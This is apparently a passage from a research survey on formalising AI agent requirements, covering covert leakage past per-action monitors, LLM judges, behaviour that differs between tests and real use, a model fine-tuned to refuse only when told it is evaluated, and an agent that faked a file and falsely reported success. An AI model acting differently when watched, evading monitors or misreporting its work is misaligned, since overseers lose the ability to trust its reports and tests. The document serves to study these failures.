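Pandey and colleagues divide an agent's authorisation policy into five parts, one of which is the purpose requirement. The other four mostly concern single runs. An agent breaks an intent rule when it takes an action outside the user's task, such as forwarding a document to a stranger. It breaks a consent rule when it discloses more than the user agreed to, and a delegation rule when it uses borrowed authority without the required recheck. It breaks a provenance rule when it writes data from an untrusted source to a place where such data is not allowed. Each violation has happened by a definite point in the trace, so these rules are safety properties.

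A monitor may still need to remember earlier parts of the run. Pandey and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, a small open model, a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made little difference (20 of 60). A guard that kept a running total eliminated the violations and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit.

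Rules about labelled data are a borderline case. Taint tracking attaches a label to sensitive data and passes the label on to whatever the software derives from that data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses it to build an agent called Fides. A label can list the people who may read a piece of data, and Fides then refuses any tool call that would send the data to someone else. The requirement "labelled data must not influence what outsiders see" is relational. Taint tracking replaces it with a stricter rule that a single run can violate: nothing with the label may reach an outsider. Enforcing this rule also enforces the original requirement, but it blocks some harmless messages.

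Nobody can say precisely which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so the basic approach gives the answer the labels of everything in the prompt. Once the scheduling assistant's model has read the full calendar, every offer it writes carries the calendar's label, and the colleague is not allowed to receive it. This amounts to the earlier ban on writing to the network after reading a file. To let the assistant work, a developer has to exempt the offer, and the labels then no longer stop the reason from influencing which slot the offer names.

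Costa and colleagues prove that their method can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers the data each action carries but not the agent's choice of action. Sending "slot 11" has the same effect whatever the calendar contains, so it satisfies explicit secrecy even if the agent chose slot 11 because of the interview. They considered full noninterference "too restrictive" because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent had called a tool that can read secrets.

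Label-based defences are nevertheless effective against the leaks they target. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) puts the checks in software that runs outside the agent's model and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. In the paper's tests, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative defence. Where needed, a separate language model compares the proposed output with the protected records. This comparison can catch a paraphrased secret, but it cannot show whether a different secret would have led to a different message.

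Pandey and colleagues surveyed six guardrails for agents, including Fides. They credited each design with the strongest monitoring its published description supports, and did not run the software. By this measure, having a person approve each tool call separately covers none of the eight types of violation, while Fides and another system, SAFEFLOW, cover seven. All six miss violations of the purpose requirement because none compares two runs.

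### Language models as monitors

To test how this limit affects real models, Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models, available in June 2026, to judge a scheduling assistant. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a pair of runs that had the same free slots but different hidden reasons and different offers, and repeated each scenario three times. In the single-action condition, a judge saw one action at a time and could allow or block it. In the paired condition, the same model saw both runs together. The two controls were a harmless pair, in which the assistant offered the same slot both times, and an obvious violation, in which it forwarded information to an outsider.

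| Judge | Leak flagged, both runs | Leak blocked, single actions | Harmless control blocked, single actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the other six | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Each number is out of 30 repetitions, and a repetition counts as blocked if the judge blocked at least one action in it. All nine judges blocked the obvious violation every time, so none of them simply approves everything. Kimi-K2.6 blocked three leaking cases, which amounted to 3 of the 180 actions it saw, but it also blocked a harmless one. Llama-4-Maverick blocked 17 of 30 repetitions, which shows that a model can have the necessary evidence and still miss the violation.

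The paired results are weaker evidence than they look. Pandey and colleagues report no control in which the judges saw pairs of harmless runs, so we cannot tell how often the judges would flag such a pair. This matters when agents behave randomly. Suppose a judge flags any pair of runs with different offers. Given one run with a meeting and one with an interview, it would flag the leaking assistant 42% of the time and the assistant that ignores the reason 37.5% of the time.

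Xu's experiments include the missing control and separate the effect of a second run from the effect of better instructions. In a simulated service, an assistant answered a customer's request for a personal detail, and sometimes returned another customer's detail instead. Xu drew the values so that a single transcript looked the same in both cases. Nine models then acted as monitors:

| What the monitor received | Balanced accuracy |
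|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% |
| One run, with instructions to imagine a second and compare | 50.4% |
| Two real runs, without a rule for comparing them | 65.8% |
| Two real runs and a comparison rule | 90.0% |

In the second real run, the other customer's data had changed, so an answer that changed with it was evidence of a leak. Imagining that run could not replace it, because the monitors usually repeated the value they had already seen, and their imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. More reasoning about a single transcript is therefore unlikely to help detect this kind of leak.

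### An audit, and a false positive

The theorem limits what monitors can detect, but it does not establish whether a given agent leaks. Pandey and colleagues therefore audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling agent. Following a preregistered plan, they fixed the free and busy slots, varied only the hidden reason, and alternated between the two conditions. They also required the agent to share availability in most runs, so that it could not pass by refusing to answer. They found no violations in 80 episodes, which puts the violation rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence for episodes like those tested. The result is weak evidence about other tasks or models.

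Their first analysis had reached the opposite conclusion. It found a statistically significant signal, apparently a covert leak, that persisted across random seeds. When they read the messages, they found that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to appear more often in one condition. They had defined disclosure as the slots, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient. The difference in wording did not count, so they classified the signal as a false positive.

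That verdict depends on α. If the wording did vary with the hidden reason, a colleague who knew the pattern could use it to guess the reason. A policy that protects the reason from such a colleague needs an α that includes the wording, and under that α the same signal would be a true positive. An analyst who chooses α after seeing the results could dismiss a real leak, so α should be defined beforehand.

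In Xu's tests, monitors that compared only the detail the customer had requested caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Monitors that compared the whole answer caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of harmless cases, because the wording varies from run to run even when nothing leaks.

### What a developer can do

Pandey and colleagues list three ways to detect violations of the purpose requirement, along with one way to prevent them.

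A developer who accepts false alarms could use a monitor that blocks every message after the assistant has read the reasons. This would stop the leak, but it would also stop the assistant from doing its job. A less strict monitor that flags every offer of slot 11 would raise alarms equally often for the leaking assistant and the one that ignores the reason, so the alarms would not distinguish them.

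An offline audit, like the one of Claude Sonnet 4.6, avoids this problem because the auditor chooses the calendars and knows which one produced each message. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that without this matching of messages to calendars, even the exact distribution of an agent's messages generally does not determine how much the agent leaks. But an audit covers only the contexts the auditor thought to try.

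The developer can instead compare runs while the agent is in use, by re-running each request with a different private context. Some existing defences already re-run agents, but they target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the agent reads. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2025) runs the agent a second time with a neutral prompt in place of the user's task, but keeps everything the agent's tools have returned. If the agent makes a similar tool call in both runs, the call probably came from hidden instructions, so the defence raises an alarm. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) keeps the user's task and weakens the instructions in the outside material. If the agent no longer makes a proposed tool call, the defence treats that call as suspicious. Both methods roughly double the cost of running the agent.

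These defences, which were not among the six in Pandey and colleagues' survey, show that comparing runs is practical, but they do not test the purpose requirement. MELON keeps the private data the same in both runs, so it cannot detect whether the data influenced an offer. It also raises an alarm when the runs agree, whereas a test for covert leakage would flag runs that differ. AttriGuard checks for a difference, but it changes the force of outside instructions, not the private facts. A test of the scheduling assistant would have to change the hidden reason while keeping the request and the free slots the same.

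Comparing runs also requires a statement of what the agent may depend on. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving an account number. The agent has to look the number up, so a tool's output legitimately determines part of the transfer. In 24 matched cases, Ahad and colleagues moved a required value from the user's request to a legitimate tool's output and left the action unchanged. In every case, a score measuring the influence of outside material moved towards "attack". They also tested AttriGuard, which blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of matched unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Influence alone does not distinguish permitted from forbidden dependence. The function D in the purpose requirement draws that distinction.

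Developers can avoid the monitoring problem by withholding the private information from the model. If the model receives only a list of free and busy slots, the reason a slot is busy cannot affect its offer, provided that the surrounding software also keeps the reason out. Where the agent needs the full calendar for other work, the developer can generate the outgoing message in a separate run that receives only the authorised view. This requires an extra run and loses any help the private context would have given. For example, an assistant that is not told about the interview cannot deliberately avoid scheduling the team meeting immediately after it.

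## Consistent behaviour across contexts, including tests and real use

A consistency requirement compares runs that differ in something irrelevant, such as the phrasing of a request, the user's name, or whether the run is a test. These features need not be secret, whereas the purpose requirement compares runs that differ in something private. Consistency matters because people who have seen an agent act in one context want to know how it will act in another.

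Write c ~ c′ if two contexts differ only in irrelevant features. Let β_c be the probability distribution of the agent's policy-relevant behaviour in context c, ignoring differences such as a choice between two equivalent greetings. The agent is consistent with tolerance δ if

TV(β_c, β_c′) ≤ δ whenever c ~ c′

where TV is the total variation distance. This is approximate noninterference with the irrelevant feature in place of the secret.

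Small tolerances can add up. If δ is 0.05 and the relation ~ only links requests that differ by one word, ten one-word changes could shift the distribution by as much as 0.5 without any single change violating the requirement. The relation should therefore link every pair of contexts in which the system should behave the same way, not just those that differ slightly.

### Which differences should not matter

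A developer, customer or regulator has to decide which features are irrelevant, because the formula does not determine this. The answer depends on the behaviour in question. The language of a request should affect the language of the reply, but not whether the agent agrees to help. The scheduling assistant should consider a colleague's time zone when offering a slot, but not their surname. An agent can also be too consistent. If a child and a pharmacist ask for the maximum dose of a drug, a good assistant may answer them differently.

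Some requirements allow behaviour to change between contexts, but only in one direction. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after a felony was added to the defendant's criminal record. A longer record can justify a harsher decision, so the right condition is an inequality: adding a felony must not make bail more likely.

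Fluri and colleagues introduced consistency checks for tasks where people cannot tell whether a model's answer is correct, either because the model is better than they are or because nobody knows the answer yet. Conflicting answers still reveal a mistake. They tested legal judgements, chess and forecasting. A chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions, and GPT-4 predicted that sports records would move in both directions over time.

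### Forecasts that must fit together

Forecasting gives the clearest examples because probability theory settles which answers are compatible. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, define a check as a relation between questions together with a condition on the answers. If F(P) is the probability that a model states for event P, two of their ten conditions are:

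- **Negation:** F(P) + F(not P) = 1
- **Conjunction:** max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q))

If a model answers each question in a separate run, the negation check is a 2-safety property, because two runs are enough to show a violation. The conjunction check can require three runs. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 that a colleague will accept an invitation, 0.7 that a room will be free, and 0.4 that both will happen. The three answers conflict because the first two imply a probability of at least 0.5 that both will happen, yet any two of the answers are consistent. If the model answered all three questions in one run, a monitor could check that run alone.

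A model that samples its answers may state 48% in one run and 50% in the next, so almost every forecaster would fail a strict condition. Paleka and colleagues therefore score how large each violation is. They count a negation check as failed when the probabilities given for an event and its negation are at least as incompatible as 50% and 60%.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure how inconsistent a model's stated probabilities are by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting at them. They asked 15 models about future stock returns, with one question per session. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two adjacent ranges of returns, but 0.8167 for the combined range. A gambler who buys bets on the two ranges and sells a bet on the combined range gains 0.033 whatever happens. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002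 for the most consistent model to 0.199 for the least. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the profit tenfold.

Sampling noise explains only part of this inconsistency. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. Averaging ten runs per question reduced violations by 42% for sets of answers that should add up to 1, and by 53% for events where one implies another. Averaging ten independent runs would shrink purely random errors by at least two-thirds, so part of the inconsistency lies in the model's average answers. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the law of total probability, which relates four answers: the probability of A, the probability of B, the probability of A if B happens, and the probability of A if B doesn't happen. Of seven models, two were consistent to within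 about 2 percentage points on average, while others had errors that persisted when the questions were reworded.

Passing one consistency check is weak evidence that a model will pass others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's conjunction violations fell by 75%, but its negation violations rose by 46%. Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to read a group of related forecasts, along with the reasoning behind each, and revise them together, which reduced all three kinds of violation they measured by 82–90% and the average squared forecasting error by 9%.

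Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. For the same reason, an agent that behaves identically in tests and in real use may behave badly in both.

### The test as a protected input

Developers test agents to predict how they will behave in real use. The prediction is sound if the agent satisfies noninterference, where the protected input is whether it is being tested. This means that, for the same task, the distribution of the agent's behaviour does not depend on that input.

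Suppose the scheduling assistant ignores the hidden reason during tests but uses it in real use:

| Setting | P(slot 10), meeting | P(slot 10), interview | P(slot 10), overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Real use | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

An audit comparing the two reasons during tests finds no leak, but in real use the total variation distance between their output distributions is 0.3. Comparing the overall rate of slot 10 between tests and real use also misses the problem, because the rate is 0.75 in both. An evaluator has to compare tests with real use separately for each reason, which gives a distance of 0.15 for meetings and the same for interviews.

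The protected input here is whether a run is a test, which is harder to vary than a calendar entry. An auditor can add an interview to a test calendar, but any run the auditor sets up is a test. The auditor can therefore only change the cues that suggest a test, or compare test runs with records of real ones.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. A model with this ability can still satisfy noninterference, since it may recognise a test and act as it would anyway. A model can also violate noninterference without a strategic motive, by responding to the formatting typical of tests without any representation of being tested.

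### How information limits the gap

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) bounds the difference in an agent's behaviour between settings by how much the agent can learn about which setting it is in. Let R be the setting (test or real use), Z everything the agent observes, and A its action. Each action has a loss between 0 and B, and the risk gap is the difference in average loss between the two settings. The mutual information I(Z;R) measures how much observing Z reduces uncertainty about R, here in nats (one bit is about 0.693 nats).

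The derivation has four steps, where P and Q are the distributions of actions in tests and in real use:

1. If an action has the same loss in both settings, the risk gap is at most B × TV(P, Q). The worst case is that all the probability that shifts between the settings moves from actions with loss 0 to actions with loss B.
2. Let M be the equal mixture of P and Q. By the triangle inequality, TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(P, M) + TV(Q, M). Pinsker's inequality bounds each term by √(½ × KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from M, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Combining the terms gives TV(P, Q) ≤ √(2J), where J is the average of the two divergences.
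3. If half of all runs are tests, J equals I(A;R), the information that the action carries about the setting.
4. The agent learns about the setting only through Z, so its action cannot carry more information about the setting than Z does: I(A;R) ≤ I(Z;R).

Therefore:

risk gap ≤ B × √(2 × I(Z;R))

Santos-Grueiro's appendix reaches 2B instead of B in the first step and then drops the factor of 2 by convention. The constant B is correct for losses between 0 and B.

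The bound is informative only when cues are weak. Losses lie between 0 and B, so the risk gap can never exceed B, and the bound rules nothing out once I(Z;R) reaches 0.5 nats. An unmistakable cue carries 0.693 nats, which gives a limit of 1.18B, and a cue that identifies the setting correctly 95% of the time carries about 0.5 nats. A cue that is right 62% of the time carries 0.029 nats and limits the gap to 0.24B. To use the bound, an evaluator needs an upper limit on the information. A classifier that recognises tests poorly does not provide one, because the agent may notice cues that the classifier misses.

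The first step also requires the same loss function in both settings, although Santos-Grueiro lets the loss depend on the setting and states that the bound does not assume equal losses. Suppose an agent always deletes a certain file. In a test, the file is a dummy and the loss is 0, but in real use the file is valuable and the loss is B. The agent behaves identically in both settings and may have no information about which one it is in, yet the risk gap is B. The theorem therefore limits differences in behaviour, but it limits differences in harm only if the evaluator scores a test action by the harm it would do in real use.

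The formula also depends on the assumption that half of all runs are tests. If only 1% were, a cue that perfectly identified tests would carry 0.056 nats of information, and the formula would give 0.33B even though the true gap could be B. The information therefore has to be calculated as if tests and real use were equally common, even when they are not.

### Training a model to ignore the cue

If information about the setting allows behaviour to diverge, a developer could try to remove that information from the model. Santos-Grueiro tested this on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. During fine-tuning, a small neural network called a probe predicted the setting from the internal state of the model's last layer. The updates trained the model both to do its task and to make the probe fail. A coefficient, called the pressure below, controlled how strongly the updates worked against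 the probe, and it rose from zero over 80 training steps.

Simple cues stood in for "test" and "real use" in three tasks:

- **Flat Earth:** The prompt describes the user as a scientist or a flat-earther. The fault is to tell the flat-earther that the Earth is flat.
- **Year trigger:** The prompt gives the year as 2025 or 2026. The fault is to write database code that deletes a table when the year is 2026.
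- **Debug marker:** The prompt may start with a debug marker. The fault is to reveal a memorised key when it does.

| Task | Model | Did the fault stop? | Could the probe still read the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Earth | Qwen | Yes, at a pressure of about 1.0 | No, from about 0.5 |
| Flat Earth | Llama | Yes, at about 0.375, but it returned | Yes at 0.375, no at much higher pressure |
| Year trigger | Qwen | No | Yes |
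| Year trigger | Llama | Yes, at about 0.56–0.75, but it returned | Yes |
| Debug marker | Qwen | Yes, at about 0.83 | No |
| Debug marker | Llama | Yes, at about 0.44–0.63; it returned, then stopped again | Yes |

In all three Llama tasks, the fault stopped at some level of pressure while the probe could still read the cue, so a readable cue does not show that the model acts on it. (For the year trigger, one figure caption describes the probe as near chance, but the main text and summary table contradict it.) With Qwen in the flat-Earth task, the probe failed at about half the pressure needed to stop the fault, so a failing probe does not show that the fault has gone. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the training discourages a model from depending on its setting but does not guarantee that it will stop.

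The measurements are coarse because each fault rate comes from one fixed prompt, greedy decoding and a keyword search, so it is effectively either 0% or 100%. In the flat-Earth task, the evaluation used only the flat-earther prompt. When the probe failed and the fault remained, the model might still have been distinguishing between the two users, or it might have started telling everyone that the Earth is flat. Running the scientist prompt as well would have shown which had happened.

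### What passing a test leaves open

A companion paper examines what evaluators can infer from behaviour alone. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that a test cannot identify an agent's overall policy (how it would act in every situation) under three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The possible policies include some that respond to cues about whether a run is a test.
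3. Two different policies agree in every situation that the test covers and differ somewhere else.

The two policies choose each action with the same probability in every tested situation, so their test records have the same distribution. No analysis of those records can tell the policies apart, however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

The argument relies mostly on the third assumption, which already states that the test misses the difference. Its practical importance depends on whether real agents can have such policies. To show that they can, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on about 1,500 examples to output a "refuse" label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and a "comply" label when told that it was deployed. On new prompts, it output the intended label every time.

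The switch depended on the exact wording. When Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two-thirds of them. It refused in 32% of the cases meant as evaluation and 35% of those meant as deployment, so the setting barely affected its answers any more. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can create a policy that changes its behaviour in response to a fixed phrase, but not that models develop such policies without being trained to, or that they would recognise a test by its meaning.

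A simulation shows how much policies that look alike in tests can differ in deployment. An agent crosses a grid containing lava, and guardrails are always visible in tests but only half the time in deployment. One policy is always careful, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful policy failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, those rates rose to 0.024% and 48.4%.

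Despite the theorem, a test can still expose a fault and measure how often it occurs in the situations the test covers. Santos-Grueiro explicitly denies that testing is useless or that good behaviour in a test implies deception. The result also matters much less if the evaluator draws test situations at random from real use and the agent cannot tell tests from real use. Two policies could then disagree undetected only in situations the sample missed, which are likely to be rare. Access to a model's internal states might let the evaluator distinguish two policies that act alike in tests, but only if their internal computations differ during those tests.

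### Matched comparisons in practice

Evaluators therefore try to make tests resemble real use, and measure how well they have succeeded. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested whether AI research assistants would sabotage safety research. In these tests, a second language model played the user and invented the results of tool calls, which can make a scenario look artificial.

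A model might recognise a test from this simulated environment or from the task itself, since few real users ask for work that offers an opportunity for sabotage. To separate these two cues, Souly and colleagues summarised the tasks in records of their own institute's use of the coding agent Claude Code, then reran those tasks in the simulated environment. The original and rerun sessions have similar tasks but different environments. A third set of sessions used sabotage scenarios in the simulated environment.

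Models were then shown pairs of transcripts and asked which one came from an evaluation. When both transcripts showed ordinary tasks, the best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. But the models tended to recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the situations were so sensitive. A realistic environment does not solve this problem, although a model given such a task in real use might also suspect a test.

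Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. The transcript comparison makes this result more credible, but it measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether its behaviour changes. Without prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, compared with 17.1% for the pre-release Opus 4.5. The researchers had no access to GPT-5's reasoning, so the absence of such remarks from GPT-5 is weak evidence that it did not suspect a test.

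More recent models can easily spot simulated tests. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether a test transcript or a real one was more realistic. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test transcript half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in 10% of comparisons, Opus 4.8 in 2% and GPT-5.5 in 1%. Revising each simulated message with feedback from the model under test raised these rates to 26%, 7% and 6%.

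Ahlqvist and colleagues also recreated 50 real Claude Code sessions from their opening messages, so that each test had the same task as the real session. Even with the better of their two methods for improving realism, the recreated sessions won less than 20% of realism comparisons with the real ones for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The simulated environment therefore still reveals that a session is a test when the task is the same.

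Comparing behaviour directly is a more complete test of consistency. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety validity gap as the absolute difference in a safety measure, such as the refusal rate, between two contexts that have the same meaning but differ in how much they resemble a test. In the paper's experiment with 2,587 matched pairs of prompts, a small DeepSeek model firmly refused 16.5% of requests presented as real and 10.7% of the same requests presented as hypothetical, a gap of 5.8 percentage points. Compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%) because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers.

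In a larger experiment, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and with four other framings. The framing changed the compliance rate by a statistically significant amount in 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing. The largest increase was 30.1 percentage points, for Qwen2-7B with a hypothetical framing. When they ran identical harmless prompts twice, the average difference was 0.14 points, so noise in the measuring software does not explain these effects. That control does not show how much a neutral rewording of the same length would change compliance.

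The framings also do not isolate the effect of being tested. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and to 13.2% when it mentioned that a grader would assess the response, so both additions made the models more cautious by similar amounts. Someone also has to decide whether a hypothetical framing is irrelevant. It probably is for instructions that are equally dangerous either way, but it may not be for a question about what the model would do.

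Nayan and colleagues also found that a model that recognises tests does not necessarily behave inconsistently. Of 37 open models, 24 could distinguish test conversations from real ones better than chance, and the models best at this were the least affected by how harmful requests were framed. As in Santos-Grueiro's experiments, internal cues could outlast the behaviour associated with them. When Nayan and colleagues reworded questions about whether the model was under oversight, one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe could still read the answer from its internal state almost perfectly.

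The safety validity gap compares one rate at a time, so it is at most the total variation distance and can be much smaller. It can be zero even for an agent that behaves inconsistently, as with the overall rate of slot 10 in the example above.

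## Non-deception: which parts can be stated over traces

An agent can behave the same way in every context and still mislead the people it works for. Users rarely watch each step an agent takes, so they depend on its account of what it did. That account can be false by mistake, it can contradict information the agent had, or the agent can give it in order to make someone believe something false, which is what philosophers usually mean by deception. Each case requires different evidence, and a single run normally shows only that the account is false.

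### False statements

One trace is enough to show that a statement is false if the trace also records the truth. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) relies on this to check agents that work in simulated email, shopping and payment applications. In one task, a user asks an agent to return a cabinet and forward the return-label email to a friend, but the label attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created a text file with the attachment's name, emailed it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

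A language model audits each report by comparing it with what the agent had observed by that point. A tool's reply counts as known only from the following turn. The auditor checks for explicit false claims, omissions of important facts the agent already knew, and evasive wording about a known problem. An honestly reported failure does not count as deception. Zhang and colleagues judge only the agent's reporting, not its intentions.

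Some statements can't be checked against any single trace. Suppose a manager asks the scheduling assistant whether the hidden reason affected its choice of slot, and the assistant answers no. The answer is true for the assistant that ignores the reason and false for the one that leaks it, but both can produce the same conversation. The manager can therefore check the answer only by comparing runs with different reasons.

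### Belief as a difference in behaviour

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false, and researchers disagree about what it means for a language model to believe something. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence:

- **Context:** The model's context clearly states the fact, for example in a tool's reply.
- **Neutral questioning:** The model denies the fact under some pressure or incentive, but states it when the researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
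- **Training:** The model performs well on training data that it could not have learnt without absorbing the fact.

Evidence from the context appears within a single trace. Neutral questioning requires comparing runs from two contexts, and evidence from training may not appear in any trace.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception in 2023 that refers only to behaviour. They state it in structural causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. An analyst can fix one variable and work out how the others would change. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

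1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. Roughly, it intentionally causes an outcome if it would have been content with another policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and its opponent sees this before deciding whether to attack. The signaller earns 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent earns 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller does best by always defending, and the opponent does best by attacking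 only if the signaller retreats.

When the signaller is weak, this is deception:

- **The opponent's false belief:** The opponent holds back, just as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. Had it seen the weakness, it would have attacked.
- **The signaller's intention:** Defending earns the weak signaller 2 points, while retreating would bring an attack and earn only 1. If the opponent were certain to hold back, retreating would earn 3 points and the signaller would retreat. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack.
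- **The signaller's own belief:** The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak. It would not act differently on seeing that it was weak, so it does not believe that it is strong.

Each of these tests compares what an agent did with what it would have done if the facts had been different, so a single trace is not enough to evaluate them. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks for deception in every possible setting of the game. They used it during training to reject deceptive policies, and the signaller learnt the best honest policy. They note that this check may be infeasible for larger problems and suggest sampling the settings instead.

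Under this definition, the weak signaller does not believe that it is weak either, even though it has seen that it is, because it acts the same way in both cases. An assistant that reports "booked" after every attempt likewise has no belief about whether the booking succeeded, unless some other action, such as trying again, depends on the outcome. Ward's definition can still classify this assistant as deceptive, because it requires only that the deceiver does not believe φ. But a rule against asserting what one believes to be false would miss an agent that makes the same claim and acts the same way whether or not the claim is true.

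### Knowledge as a hyperproperty

Replacing belief with knowledge avoids this problem, because knowledge depends on what an agent has observed and not on how it acts. Two runs are equivalent, written t ≡ t′, if the agent has made the same observations in both. On run t of a system T, the agent knows a fact if the fact holds on every run t′ ∈ T with t ≡ t′. For example, an assistant that sees an error message knows that its booking failed if the booking failed on every run with the same observations. Knowledge therefore depends on the whole set of runs. If the calendar tool could wrongly report an error and produce the same observations after a successful booking, the assistant would not know that its booking had failed, even on runs where the tool worked correctly.

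The definition can be nested. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* gives a formula for one agent knowing that another does not know whether a fact holds. Applied to an assistant and its manager, the formula describes an opportunity to deceive. It holds when, on every run the assistant cannot tell apart from the actual one, the manager's observations fit both a run where the booking succeeded and a run where it failed. Such formulas take a lot of computation to check because they switch between "for all runs" and "there is a run".

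Knowledge is always true, since an agent cannot tell a run apart from itself. The manager's false belief therefore cannot be a kind of knowledge, but the assistant's side of the exchange can be stated in these terms. The following requirement forbids the assistant from reporting a success when it knows that the task failed:

ND = { T : for every t ∈ T in which the assistant reports success, there is a t′ ∈ T with t ≡ t′ in which the task succeeded }

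Here ≡ compares only what the assistant had observed before its report, so later discoveries do not count against it.

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to book slot 10. The calendar tool can confirm the booking, return an error or fail to reply. An error always means that there is no booking. Confirmations are occasionally wrong, and a request that gets no reply sometimes succeeds. The assistant could then produce these runs, among others:

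| Tool's reply | Slot booked? | Assistant's report | Is the report false? | Does the assistant know that it is false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Yes | "Booked" | No | No |
| Confirmation | No | "Booked" | Yes | No, because confirmations usually mean a booking |
| No reply | No | "Booked" | Yes | No, because the request could have succeeded |
| Error | No | "Booked" | Yes | Yes |
| Error | No | "Not booked" | No | No |

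Only the run in which the assistant received an error but reported "booked" violates ND. The requirement rightly allows the run in which the assistant trusted a wrong confirmation, but also allows the one in which the assistant received no reply and presented a guess as a fact.

A stricter requirement would allow the assistant to report success only when it knows that the booking succeeded. This rules out the guess, but also the honest mistake. It is equivalent to the trace property "every report of success is true", provided that the report depends only on the assistant's observations and its own random choices. If the assistant reports success without knowing that the booking succeeded, some run has the same observations but no booking. The assistant could make the same report in that run, where it would be false. Conversely, an assistant that falsely reports success cannot have known that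 the booking succeeded.

ND does not reduce to a trace property in this way. Like generalised noninterference, it requires certain runs to exist, so no finite collection of runs can refute it without further knowledge of the system. An auditor therefore has to know how the calendar tool works as well as what the assistant did.

The requirement also becomes too weak if the tool is slightly unreliable. If one in 10,000 errors follows a successful booking, the assistant never strictly knows that its booking failed, so ND lets it report "booked" after every error. A probability limit fixes this, such as a rule that the assistant must not report success when the probability of success, given what it has observed, is below 5%.

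Even then, a violation shows only that the assistant had the information, whether or not it took that information into account. An assistant that received the error 40,000 tokens earlier and overlooked it still counts as knowing about it. The requirement also misses omissions, because an assistant that lists its completed tasks and leaves out the failed booking has reported nothing false.

### Intention and the limits of observation

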